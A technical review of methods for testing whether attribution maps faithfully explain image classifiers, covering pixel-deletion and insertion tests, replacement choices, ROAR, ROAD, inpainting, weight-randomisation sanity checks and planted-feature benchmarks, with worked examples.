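| Each feature shown alone | How well the network recognises a class from one feature | Shape 0.56, texture 0.57 |
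| Shuffling and bilateral filter | How much accuracy depends on what each edit removes | Keeps 28% or 83% without local or global shape, 80% without texture |
| Distortion and blur at similar SDI | The same, with an attempt to equalise the damage | Keeps less accuracy under blur |

These results are compatible, because a network can recognise shape and texture about equally well, follow texture when the two disagree, and still fail on an object cut into small squares. Similarly, the horse's head and body were redundant, so hiding one of them had a very different effect from showing it alone.

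Kim and colleagues tried the benchmark of Burgert and colleagues on networks trained to favour shape and found that it indicated a shift towards texture, which they regard as a failure of the benchmark. But training on repainted images may lead a network to use shape without making it depend on shape, since the original photographs still contain both shape and texture. A suppression test could then correctly show no greater dependence on shape, even if the network classifies by shape more often when shape and texture conflict.

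To predict how a classifier will cope with blurred or greyscale images, an analyst should suppress the feature as strongly as is expected in practice. This doesn't require a common scale for comparing the damage done by different edits. Cue-conflict tests are more useful for predicting how the classifier will label an object whose features point to different classes, such as a toy car with a fur cover. Ranking shape against texture in general does require a common scale, and an edit can also lower accuracy simply because it makes the image unlike the training data.

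## How removing pixels distorts the measurement

If a network's score falls when an analyst removes some pixels, those pixels may have carried evidence for the class. But the altered image may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and a network's output for such an image can be erratic regardless of what the pixels showed. The analyst can't tell these two causes apart from the fall in the score alone. This ambiguity affects occlusion, LIME and RISE, which build attribution maps from such falls, as well as the tests researchers use to decide whether a map is faithful.

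### Lost evidence or a strange image

Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.9. Removing the 10% of pixels that an attribution map ranks highest lowers the score to 0.5, while removing a random 10% lowers it to 0.6. Then 0.3 of the 0.4 drop would have happened without any ranking, and only 0.1 is specific to the map. Part of the 0.3 comes from lost evidence, since random pixels carry some too, and the rest is a side effect of editing the image.

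Removing pixels at random can have large effects. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) show photographs in which random masks changed the answers of a ResNet and a ViT although most of the content was still visible. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) found that VGG-16's accuracy and scores on ImageNet photographs fell faster when they removed pixels at random than when they removed them in the order Grad-CAM ranked them. By this measure, a random map would be better than Grad-CAM.

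The pattern of the mask probably explains much of this. Grad-CAM highlights compact areas, while random pixels lie all over the image. VGG-16's first layer processes the image in windows of 3 by 3 pixels. If 10% of the pixels are removed at random, about 61% of the windows (1 − 0.9⁹) contain at least one removed pixel, compared with about 11% if the removed pixels form a single square. Scattered removal therefore disturbs far more of the first layer.

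A fairer control has the same shape as the mask under test. In the example above, suppose the map selects one compact area, and moving the mask elsewhere in the photograph lowers the score only to 0.85. By this control, 0.35 of the drop is specific to the map, so the comparison with scattered pixels understated it at 0.1. The moved mask may still cover something important, so the analyst should average over several positions.

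### What each replacement leaves behind

An image network needs a value for every pixel, so an analyst can't remove a pixel without putting something in its place. Every common replacement leaves some of the original information or adds something new, and most do both.

| Replacement | What it leaves | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black or another fixed colour | The outline of the removed area | Sharp edges, and a colour that may itself suggest a class |
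| Average colour of the training images | The outline of the removed area | A flat patch, usually with weaker edges than black |
| The region's own mean colour | The colours and layout of the image, and many edges between regions | Flat areas, as in a poster |
| Blur | Colour and coarse shape | Unusual softness in part of the image |
| Noise | The outline of the removed area | Strong contrast between neighbouring pixels |
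| Inpainting by a generative model | Whatever the model can infer from the surroundings | New content, which may include the removed feature |

Researchers call both the second and the third replacement "mean colour", but the two work very differently. LIME fills each hidden superpixel with that superpixel's own mean colour. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, tried this on a photograph that a network classified as "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. The probability fell only to 77% when they replaced every superpixel but one with its own mean colour, but to 9% when they used black instead. Both replacements were meant to hide nearly the whole image, but the patches of mean colour still formed a recognisable dog.

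They then compared eight ways of colouring hidden superpixels: black, white, red, green, blue, pink, a random colour for each superpixel, and each superpixel's own mean colour. They tested these on 100 ImageNet photographs with the CNN Inception v3. They divided each photograph into between 5 and 40 superpixels, hid more and more of them in random order, and measured the squared change in the probability of the original answer. The mean colour changed the probability least, and the difference from the other colourings grew as the superpixels became smaller, because small superpixels are already nearly uniform. The other seven colourings gave results similar to one another.

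Sokol and Flach conclude that the mean colour removes less information and advise against using it. The dog photograph supports this strongly. The larger experiment is weaker evidence, because part of the change under solid colours may come from how unusual the images look rather than from lost information. The similar results for seven colourings are averages over many classes, which would hide any association a network might have between black and one class, such as night scenes.

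The best colour also depends on the dataset. Handwritten digits in the standard MNIST dataset are white on black. Painting black over the background changes nothing, but painting it over part of an 8 can turn the digit into a normal 3.

Inpainting produces the most natural images, but it can restore the feature under test. If an analyst removes a horse's head and the generator paints in another head, the score barely changes, even if the network relies on heads. The change in score measures how much the original pixels add to what the surroundings already suggest. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) also points out that an image can look plausible to a person and still be off-distribution for the network.

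### Missingness bias in CNNs and transformers

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how much the replacement itself changes a network's answer, an effect they call missingness bias. Blacking out patches pushed a ResNet towards unrelated classes, even when the patches contained little of importance. Vision transformers were more likely to keep their original answer.

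The difference comes partly from how the two designs process an image. A CNN processes a black square like any other black object. A ViT receives its patches as a list, each with a code for its position, so an analyst can leave some of them out. The network then processes, say, 150 patches instead of 196, and the missing patches don't need to be filled in. Jain and colleagues recommend leaving patches out for transformers and found that it made explanations more reliable.

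Dropping patches has limits. The analyst needs access to the network's code, and the removed region has to match the grid of patches. The positions of the remaining patches also reveal the shape of the gap. A network that always received all 196 patches in training may react to a shorter list, so a control with randomly dropped patches is still worthwhile. Other networks combine patches in fixed grids and can't simply omit some of them.

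### The deletion test and its insertion counterpart

The deletion test, also known as pixel flipping, uses removal to judge an attribution map:

1. Rank the pixels, or small groups of pixels, from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the first group and record the network's score.
3. Replace the next group as well, record the score again, and continue until no original pixels remain.
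4. Plot the score against the share of pixels replaced and compute the area under the curve.
5. Average the area over many images.

With K equal steps and a score of f_k after step k, the area is

A = (1/K) × Σₖ (f_{k−1} + f_k) / 2,

where k runs from 1 to K. Suppose the score is 0.9 at first and then 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 as an analyst replaces one quarter of the pixels after another. The area is (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1)/4 = 0.35. A smaller area means that the score fell sooner, which counts in the map's favour.

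If removing pixels in random order gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the area is 0.425. The map, with an area of 0.35, is therefore better than chance by 0.075, but nobody could tell that from its area alone. For the same reason, the areas that Petsiuk and colleagues reported for RISE and LIME would be easier to interpret next to the area for a random ranking.

The insertion test starts with a fully replaced image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area under the score curve is better. It tests whether the highest-ranked pixels are enough for the prediction, while deletion tests whether they are necessary. When two regions are redundant, as with the horse's head and body, restoring either one raises the score sharply, but removing only one hardly lowers it.

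Insertion is equivalent to deleting the least relevant pixels first, provided that both tests use the same replacement for missing pixels. Restoring the top 30% of pixels gives the same image as deleting the bottom 70%, so the area under the curve is the same for both tests. Researchers abbreviate deleting the most relevant pixels first as MoRF and deleting the least relevant first as LeRF.

Both curves include many images in which most pixels are missing, and the network's output is least trustworthy on these images. An analyst can stop earlier, for example when the network's answer changes, but *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) notes that this adds another setting to choose.

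### How the settings change the winner

Wickstrøm and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They compared three attribution methods: LRP, the plain gradient and KernelSHAP. For each dataset they considered 18 versions of the deletion test, combining three step sizes, three pixel replacements (two kinds of noise, and blur), and maps with or without normalisation. All of these options are common in published work.

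On MNIST, with uniform noise as the replacement, the gradient had the best score at 20.23, followed by KernelSHAP at 23.94 and LRP at 25.19 (lower is better). With the same maps and network, changing only the replacement from noise to blur put LRP first at 19.31, the gradient second at 22.96 and KernelSHAP last at 24.87.

They then searched the 18 versions for the one that most favoured a chosen method. The table shows the results for 500 small chest X-rays from the PneumoniaMNIST dataset. Lower is better within each column, but values can't be compared across columns because the settings differ.

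| Attribution method | Standard settings | Settings chosen to favour LRP | Settings chosen to favour the gradient | Settings chosen to favour KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 21.31 | 43.53 | 25.86 | 26.42 |
| Gradient | 23.28 | 47.42 | 19.61 | 19.95 |
| KernelSHAP | 22.06 | 45.30 | 19.99 | 19.55 |

Each method could come first, depending on the settings. But the gradient and KernelSHAP differ by only about 0.4 in the last two columns, so they may have swapped places by chance. LRP's fall from first place to a distant last is harder to explain by chance. The ranking was harder to manipulate on ImageNet, where the gradient scored best under the standard settings and all three chosen ones.

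The proposed remedy is to rank the methods under every version of the test and average the ranks. Over all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41, where 0 is the best possible value. The standard deviations were 0.14, 0.31 and 0.30, so LRP and KernelSHAP are practically tied. Averaging makes it harder to pick a setting that gives a convenient result, but someone still has to decide which settings to include. Averaging also gives settings that produce very strange images as much weight as those that don't.

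### Giving strange images less weight

Another approach is to keep the altered images but discount the ones that look least like the training data. Qiu and colleagues do this for RISE, occlusion and LIME. They compute an "inlier score" for each altered image x′ and multiply the network's probability by it before building the map. If m is the highest similarity between an image's embedding and the direction of any class, the score is

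s = [m(x′) − m(grey)] / [m(x) − m(grey)],

where x is the original image and "grey" is the image with every pixel hidden. They limit the result to between 0 and 1. If m is 0.8 for the original, 0.2 for the grey image and 0.5 for a masked image, then s is 0.5, and a probability of 0.7 for the masked image counts as 0.35.

This avoids a strict threshold for which images to discard. But m can also fall because the mask hides the object, even if the image still looks natural. A photograph of an empty field may resemble every class less than a photograph of a horse does. The method would then reduce the probability twice for the same loss of evidence, exaggerating the horse's effect. The score also comes from a neural network, which may itself misjudge unusual images.

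### ROAR: retraining on the altered images

If the problem is that the network has never seen images with missing pixels, one solution is to train it on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed this method, called ROAR (remove and retrain), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replace a given share of the pixels that the map ranks highest with a mean value in all training and test images, then train a new network from random weights. Low accuracy is evidence that the map ranked the pixels well, because it suggests that the removed pixels held the information needed for the task.

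Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but the test then measures the new network, not the one the maps explain. Suppose a collar and a fur pattern each identify a breed of dog perfectly, and the original network uses only the collar. A faithful map highlights the collar. If an analyst removes the collars and retrains, the new network learns to use the fur and its accuracy stays near 100%, so ROAR gives the faithful map a bad score. A map that highlights both features would get a good score, although the original network ignores the fur.

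ROAR is useful for testing whether the remaining image data are enough for any network to learn the task. It also takes a lot of compute, since every combination of method and share of removed pixels requires training a new network. Testing ten methods at five levels requires 50 networks, or 150 with three repetitions of each.

### ROAD: hiding the shape of the mask

Another weakness of retraining is that the shape of the mask can reveal the class. If an attribution map highlights a whole horse, replacing those pixels with grey leaves a horse-shaped silhouette. A retrained network can learn to recognise such silhouettes, so its accuracy stays high even though every pixel of the horse is gone.

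*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reduces this leak with a test called ROAD (remove and debias), which sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise. Neighbouring missing pixels depend on each other, so ROAD solves for all of them together. If a single row of pixels has a brightness of 0.2 on one side of a three-pixel gap and 0.8 on the other, the averaging fills the gap with 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65. The edge of the mask largely disappears, and the test doesn't retrain the network.

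This works best for small gaps. A single missing pixel gets nearly its original value, so removing it has almost no effect. A large gap becomes a smooth smear. The smear hides the object, but it may be off-distribution for a network that has not been retrained, and in a detailed photograph it can still show where the mask was. ROAD therefore weakens the link between the mask's shape and the result but does not eliminate it.

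### Combining both orders of removal

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, try to separate the quality of a ranking from the choice of replacement. They score each replacement by how far it takes images outside the range the network can handle, and find that replacements with similar scores rank attribution methods in similar ways. They also subtract the area for deleting the most relevant pixels first from the area for deleting the least relevant first:

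ΔA = A_LeRF − A_MoRF.

In their tests with 40 replacements, this difference gave consistent rankings of the attribution methods.

Taking the difference between the two deletion orders helps partly because they produce matching masks. Deleting the top 30% of pixels creates exactly the same boundary between original and replaced pixels as deleting the bottom 70%. If that boundary lowers the score equally in both images, the effect cancels out. A random ranking should also give a difference of about zero, which makes the result easier to interpret than a single area.

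The cancellation is only approximate, because a boundary may matter more when 30% of the image remains than when 70% does. Agreement between replacements doesn't prove that a ranking is right, since they may all share an error. Like every deletion test, this one uses only the order of the pixels. Multiplying the highest attribution by 100 wouldn't change the result, so a good result doesn't show that the sizes of the attributions are correct.

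### Stratified inpainting: painting in the second-ranked class

Cohen and colleagues use a diffusion model to replace the highlighted pixels with evidence for another class. They chose the class that the network ranked second for the original image, because it should be the easiest to reach. Their test, stratified inpainting, works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution map and reduce it to patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
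2. Mask the highest-ranked patches, from 10% to 50% of the image in steps.
3. Have Stable Diffusion, an image generator, fill the masked patches, with the name of the second-ranked class as its prompt.
4. Give the map a score of 0 if the network's answer doesn't change to that class.
5. If it does, compute a weight between 0 and 1 and use it as the score.
6. Average the scores over many images.

If masking a photograph of a bird changes the network's answer to "jigsaw puzzle", a test that accepts any new answer would count the change as a success, but this test would not. The fifth step uses a weight to check whether the new answer comes from the painted area. The same attribution method makes a second map, using the painted image and the new class. The weight is the share of this map's top patches that lie either in the painted area or where the original map already showed evidence for the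 new class. If 60% lie in the painted area and another 15% lie where the original map showed that evidence, the weight is 0.75.

The generator has to be able to produce images of the class. Cohen and colleagues generated 20 images for each ImageNet class and kept the class if the network recognised at least half of them. This left 661 of the 1,000 classes for the CNNs and 704 for the ViT, so the results exclude many classes that are hard to generate, especially those that differ only slightly from one another.

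To compare tests, they rescaled each test's areas so that the attribution methods ranged from 0 to 1, and measured the distance between the average method and a random map. The table shows this distance for three CNNs. The AlexNet's only task was to distinguish cats from dogs.

| Replacement | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
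| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Stratified inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

For the ViT, inpainting separated the methods from random maps by 0.57, mean colour by 0.54, and blur by about the same amount. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers handle off-distribution images better, which agrees with the findings on missingness bias. But pixel deletion gave a separation of only 0.19, no better than for most of the CNNs, so the ViT's advantage depends on what replaces the removed pixels.

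A large distance from random maps is desirable, but the image generator's limitations can also produce one. Stable Diffusion has trouble with isolated areas, which is why the test uses patches instead of pixels. A random map still selects patches all over the image, and the generator may be unable to draw a cat in twenty separate squares. The random map would then fail regardless of the evidence in its patches.

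This matters for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image and often gives scattered maps. It ranked first for the CNNs under the other three replacements, while Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, did better under stratified inpainting. Cohen and colleagues suggest that removing scattered pixels produces strange images, which makes SmoothGrad look better than it is. It is just as possible that inpainting makes scattered maps look worse than they are because the generator can't fill in scattered pixels. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

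The weighting is also circular, because it uses maps from the method under test. A method that ignored the network and always highlighted the centre of the image would always get a weight of 1, because its new map would highlight exactly the area that had been painted. Most photographs show their subject near the centre, so painting there would often change the network's answer, and this useless method could score well. Without the weighting, however, the attribution methods were harder to tell apart.

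Painting over pixels can also change the network's answer without removing any evidence, because the generator may add a second object. It often did so when repainting more than 50% of the image, so Cohen and colleagues stopped at 50%. This could sometimes happen with a smaller area of empty background too.

They also asked 22 people to choose between maps in cases where stratified inpainting and another test scored different methods higher. Across 656 responses, participants strongly favoured the maps from the method that scored higher under stratified inpainting. But people judge whether a map looks sensible rather than whether it matches the network. If a classifier recognises horses by a copyright tag, most people would prefer a map that highlights the horse to the faithful map, which highlights the tag. Wang and Wang warn against combining these two qualities because a faithful map of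 an odd network will look odd.

### How researchers test attribution maps in 2026

Recent papers tend to report several tests rather than one. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) propose a version of integrated gradients that introduces an image's main structures before its details. They report insertion, deletion, the difference between the two, ROAR, ROAD, and a comparison of the attributions with the objects' positions. The table shows results for four of the ten methods they compare, using a ResNet-18 on photographs of pets.

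| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.519 | 0.140 | 0.379 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.623 | 0.077 | 0.546 |
| SAMP | 0.532 | 0.066 | 0.466 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.624 | 0.103 | 0.521 |

A different method scores best in each column, and the new method leads in insertion by only 0.001. Across all the datasets and networks, the new method was usually the best or close to it, and it had the best ROAD scores on ImageNet for all three networks. The main comparison doesn't include a random ranking, so it is unclear how much of each score a random ranking would also get.

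Kim and colleagues ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, where retraining takes much less computation than on ImageNet. When they used the new method to choose half of the pixels to remove, accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than with any other method. Within the limits of ROAR, this shows that the method finds pixels that are informative for the task.

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses stricter statistics. It proposes an attribution method for VMamba, a network that scans an image as a sequence in four directions. Kakati and Puhan chose the method's settings on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, tested it on 1,000 others, and decided in advance which comparison would be the main one. They measured ΔA, which is computed from the class score before the softmax. For the smaller of two networks, a random ranking scored 0.01,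 with a 95% interval that included zero, as expected. The new method scored 4.16, and an existing one, MambaLRP, scored 3.88.

These figures come from tests that replaced pixels with a mean colour. The new method's lead was statistically significant for both networks, at 0.28 for the smaller and 0.09 for the larger. When the tests used blur instead, they showed only that the new method was not meaningfully worse than MambaLRP on the smaller network and about equal to it on the larger. The comparison therefore still depended on the replacement, even though pixels were removed in both orders.

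The way Kakati and Puhan chose their settings may explain part of this. They tried 15 versions of their own method and five of MambaLRP, and selected the version of each that scored highest under mean-colour replacement. Their method compares each image with a reference, and on the first 1,000 photographs it beat the best version of MambaLRP only when the reference was random noise. With a mean-colour or blurred reference, its best scores were 3.83 and 3.74, against 3.85 for MambaLRP. Testing on new photographs ensures that a method wasn't tuned to those images, but it may still have been tuned to the type of replacement.

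Comparing attribution maps with the positions of objects avoids replacing pixels. Kim and colleagues include the Pointing Game, which counts how often the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object. Wang and Wang show that this can be a poor measure of faithfulness. They took a linear classifier of handwritten digits, for which the exact contribution of each pixel is known, and changed its weights so that the top left pixel added the same large amount to the score of every class. The classifier's answers didn't change, and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. But the top left pixel now had the largest contribution in every image, so the Pointing Game score of the exact contributions fell from 100% to 0%.

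## Testing attribution maps on randomised networks and planted features

A faithful attribution map should change when the network it explains changes. Researchers can check this by randomising the network's weights and computing the map again. They can also plant a feature in the training images, train a network that needs it, and see whether the map highlights it. Both tests avoid the half-deleted images used in the deletion test, but the choice of layers, task or similarity measure can still determine the result.

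### Maps that look like edges

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network, so its output can't explain how a network works. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some attribution maps for Inception v3 closely resembled this output. A person who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

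They proposed two tests:

- Weight randomisation: replace the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down towards the input, and compute the map again after each step. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.
- Label randomisation: shuffle the training labels and train a second network of the same design until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

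If the maps hardly change, the method can't be describing what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the absolute attributions, which ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class
- the rank correlation of the signed attributions
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares averages, variances and covariances within small windows
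- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which describe the directions of edges in each map

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change noticeably even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner-looking maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's.

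The results for integrated gradients and a simpler method, the gradient times the input, depended on whether the attributions kept their signs. In one example, the outline of a junco, a small bird, stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. The rank correlation of the absolute attributions also stayed high, but that of the signed attributions fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

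Multiplying by the input explains much of this. Suppose a white digit covers 20% of a black image. Multiplying the image by each of two unrelated random gradients gives two products that are zero on the same 80% of pixels. The rank correlation of their absolute values is therefore about 0.98, although the signed correlation is about zero. LRP with the ε-rule is close to the gradient times the input, so its maps can also keep the shape of the digit.

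Convolution can produce edges in an attribution map without any training. In a one-layer CNN with a 3 by 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding filter positions are active. In a uniform area, they all respond alike, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active positions differs, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

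In the label test, the gradient's maps changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still gave positive attributions to most of a handwritten digit. Highlighting the digit may be correct for both networks, however, because the one that memorises shuffled labels still has to tell the images apart, and on a black background only the digit distinguishes them.

### What survives when the top layers are random

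Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that the randomisation test and deletion tests gave conflicting results. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches in ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified the patches that mattered much better than the gradient or integrated gradients, although they had scored worse on the randomisation test.

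One reason is that randomising the top of a network leaves the bottom intact. Write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x)),

where φ is the lower layers and g is the upper layers, which become random. If φ gives the same output whatever the surface of a lake looks like, then so does g(φ(x)) for every possible g. A faithful map should give the lake an attribution near zero both before and after the randomisation. Binder and colleagues saw this in VGG-16 when they randomised the layers above the twelfth. The LRP maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and still ignored grass and water.

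Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose φ ends in two equally large groups of neurons, one ten times as active as the other. If the next layer's weights are random and centred on zero, the weaker group's total contribution to a neuron in that layer is larger in magnitude than the stronger group's in only about 6% of draws. The map will therefore usually still highlight the regions that activate the stronger group.

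In ResNets, skip connections carry each block's input past the block's weights and add it to the output. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34 and found that the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP maps barely changed, and the part that passed through the skip connection was practically identical. A test that treats unchanged maps as a failure would therefore penalise a method for correctly showing that the network still behaves in much the same way.

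Randomising all the layers removes the first problem, since no trained φ remains. Guided backpropagation's failure at full randomisation therefore needs another explanation, such as the choice of images.

### When noise gets the best score

The other reason for the disagreement lies in the similarity measure. If two maps have the same average attribution in a window, and one ignores the small constants that stabilise the formula, SSIM reduces to

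2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in that window and σ_AB is their covariance. Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, so the similarity is 0.8. Now add independent noise with a variance of 3 to each map. The covariance is still 0.8, but both variances rise to 4, and the similarity falls to 1.6/8 = 0.2. The method seems far more sensitive to the randomisation, although the noise has nothing to do with the network.

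Binder and colleagues prove that maps with no covariance have very low expected SSIM. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps explain why they do well on the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to a change in the network's parameters, but they recommend using the test only to detect a response, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Tasks where the right map is known

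Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the images used to compare trained and random networks. An ImageNet photograph usually shows one centred object, and an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network's output may also depend mostly on that object, in which case the correct maps for both networks look alike. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ.

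In the first task, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. The first network's maps highlighted the addition and the second's highlighted the digit, with both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient.

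The third task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. Only five of the ten image classes could determine the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Its maps highlighted only the espresso. The maps for a random network, and for one trained on ImageNet but not on the pairs, highlighted both photographs.

Yona and Greenfeld illustrate this with individual maps, so we don't know how often guided backpropagation's maps are right. But a few clear examples refute the claim that its maps never depend on the network. They conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both methods they tested passed it once the task was suitable.

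### Two revised randomisation tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, report that preprocessing can change the ranking. Taking absolute values discards the sign, and when each map is scaled by its own minimum and maximum, one extreme pixel can change the values of all the others. Like Binder and colleagues, they divide each map by the square root of its average squared attribution.

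They also made two revised versions of the test. The first reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them, and randomises the layers from the input upwards so that trained lower layers don't keep feeding the random ones. With this averaging, gradient-based methods did worse, while guided backpropagation and one version of LRP barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, so noise accounted for only a small part of the gap.

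The second version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attributions in each map into bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The score is the relative rise in entropy when all the weights become random. If 70% of the pixels start in one of four bins and 10% in each of the others, ξ is 0.94. If randomisation spreads them evenly, ξ rises to 1.39 and the score is 0.47. A map of pure noise has the same entropy before and after, so it scores about zero and gains nothing from being noisy.

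This solves one problem, but a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. If randomisation moved all the relevance from a horse's head to the sky without changing the values, the score would be zero.

None of the ten attribution methods was consistently best on the entropy test across four combinations of dataset and network. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. In some settings, LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below random attributions. All ten methods passed the yes-or-no version of the test, because their maps changed to some extent when the weights became random.

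Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests were. A reliable test should give stable results under tiny disturbances to the images or weights and different results under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74. In 16 comparisons, the original was never the best of the three tests, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between repetitions.

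### Randomisation tests on vision transformers

Recent studies of vision transformers still get different results from different similarity measures. The clearest case is *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which describes a transformer for medical images that produces its own attribution maps. After full randomisation, the maps were almost unchanged by cosine similarity (0.963 with the originals), but the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, and the rank correlation was negative.

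The cosine is high because the maps are smooth and never negative. If two maps each have an average attribution of 1 and vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.2, their cosine similarity is 1/1.04, or about 0.96. RISE, whose scores contain a large constant offset, also had a cosine near 1 in the same test, although its ranking of the patches had deteriorated.

In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), Pearson correlation indicated more similarity than rank correlation after the same randomisation. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) instead relies on visual inspection of maps from DeiT-small, another transformer, which degrade as more blocks are randomised. This is reasonable evidence that the maps respond somewhat to the weights, but it can't support a ranking.

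The problem also occurs outside transformers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16, and only one of its similarity measures, SSIM, showed a change in the maps, with values of about 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objections and instead uses HOG and the rank correlation of absolute attributions. But Hedström and colleagues point out that noise can also lower rank correlations.

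*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random rather than following a fixed order. It scores each method by one minus the absolute correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation, so a map in which every attribution changed sign would count as unchanged. It also shuffles the image's pixels and measures how much the map changes, which tests the map's response to the input rather than to the weights.

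### What a pass or a fail means

Passing the randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A method that used the weights to seed a random number generator would score very well, even though its maps would explain nothing. A pass therefore rules out the edge detector but gives little evidence about whether the highlighted pixels affected the output.

A failed test is more informative if the network's output changed substantially, the correct map should have changed with it, and more than one similarity measure agrees. The first condition is easy to check by correlating the class scores before and after, as Binder and colleagues did. Checking the second usually requires a task like the espresso and the baboon, where the images are arranged so that we know the right answer.

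### Pasted objects with a known role

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a larger test on this principle. They cut objects of ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The dataset has 1,000 images for each combination of object and scene class, or 100,000 in total. Each object is a third to a half the size of the scene and appears at a random position.

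They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Before testing any attribution method, they checked what each network used:

| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted onto a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives about 10% accuracy. The object network therefore needs the object, and the scene network needs the scene. The scenes without objects are the original photographs, so removing an object leaves no hole to fill.

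Yang and Kim use this knowledge to compute three scores. The model contrast score is the average attribution of the object's pixels in the object network minus the same average in the scene network. If a method gives the object 0.6 in the first network and 0.2 in the second, the score is 0.4. A method that only traces edges might give the object 0.5 in both networks and score zero.

The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. It is the share of images in which a region gets a lower attribution when the object covers it than when the original scene is visible there. The object gives no information about the class and hides part of the scene, so a higher attribution for the object counts as a false positive. A rate of 70% would mean false positives in 30% of images.

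For the third score, the input independence rate, an optimiser adjusts a pasted dog until its presence barely changes the network's class scores. In one example, the scores changed by 0.2, compared with a total magnitude of 31.9. The attribution of the region containing the dog should then hardly change either.

This last expectation is questionable. The dog may hide scenery that added 2 points to a class, and the adjusted pixels may add 2 points back. The output would be the same, but the network would be responding to the dog, so a faithful map could highlight it. The first two scores are easier to defend because they are based on the accuracies in the table.

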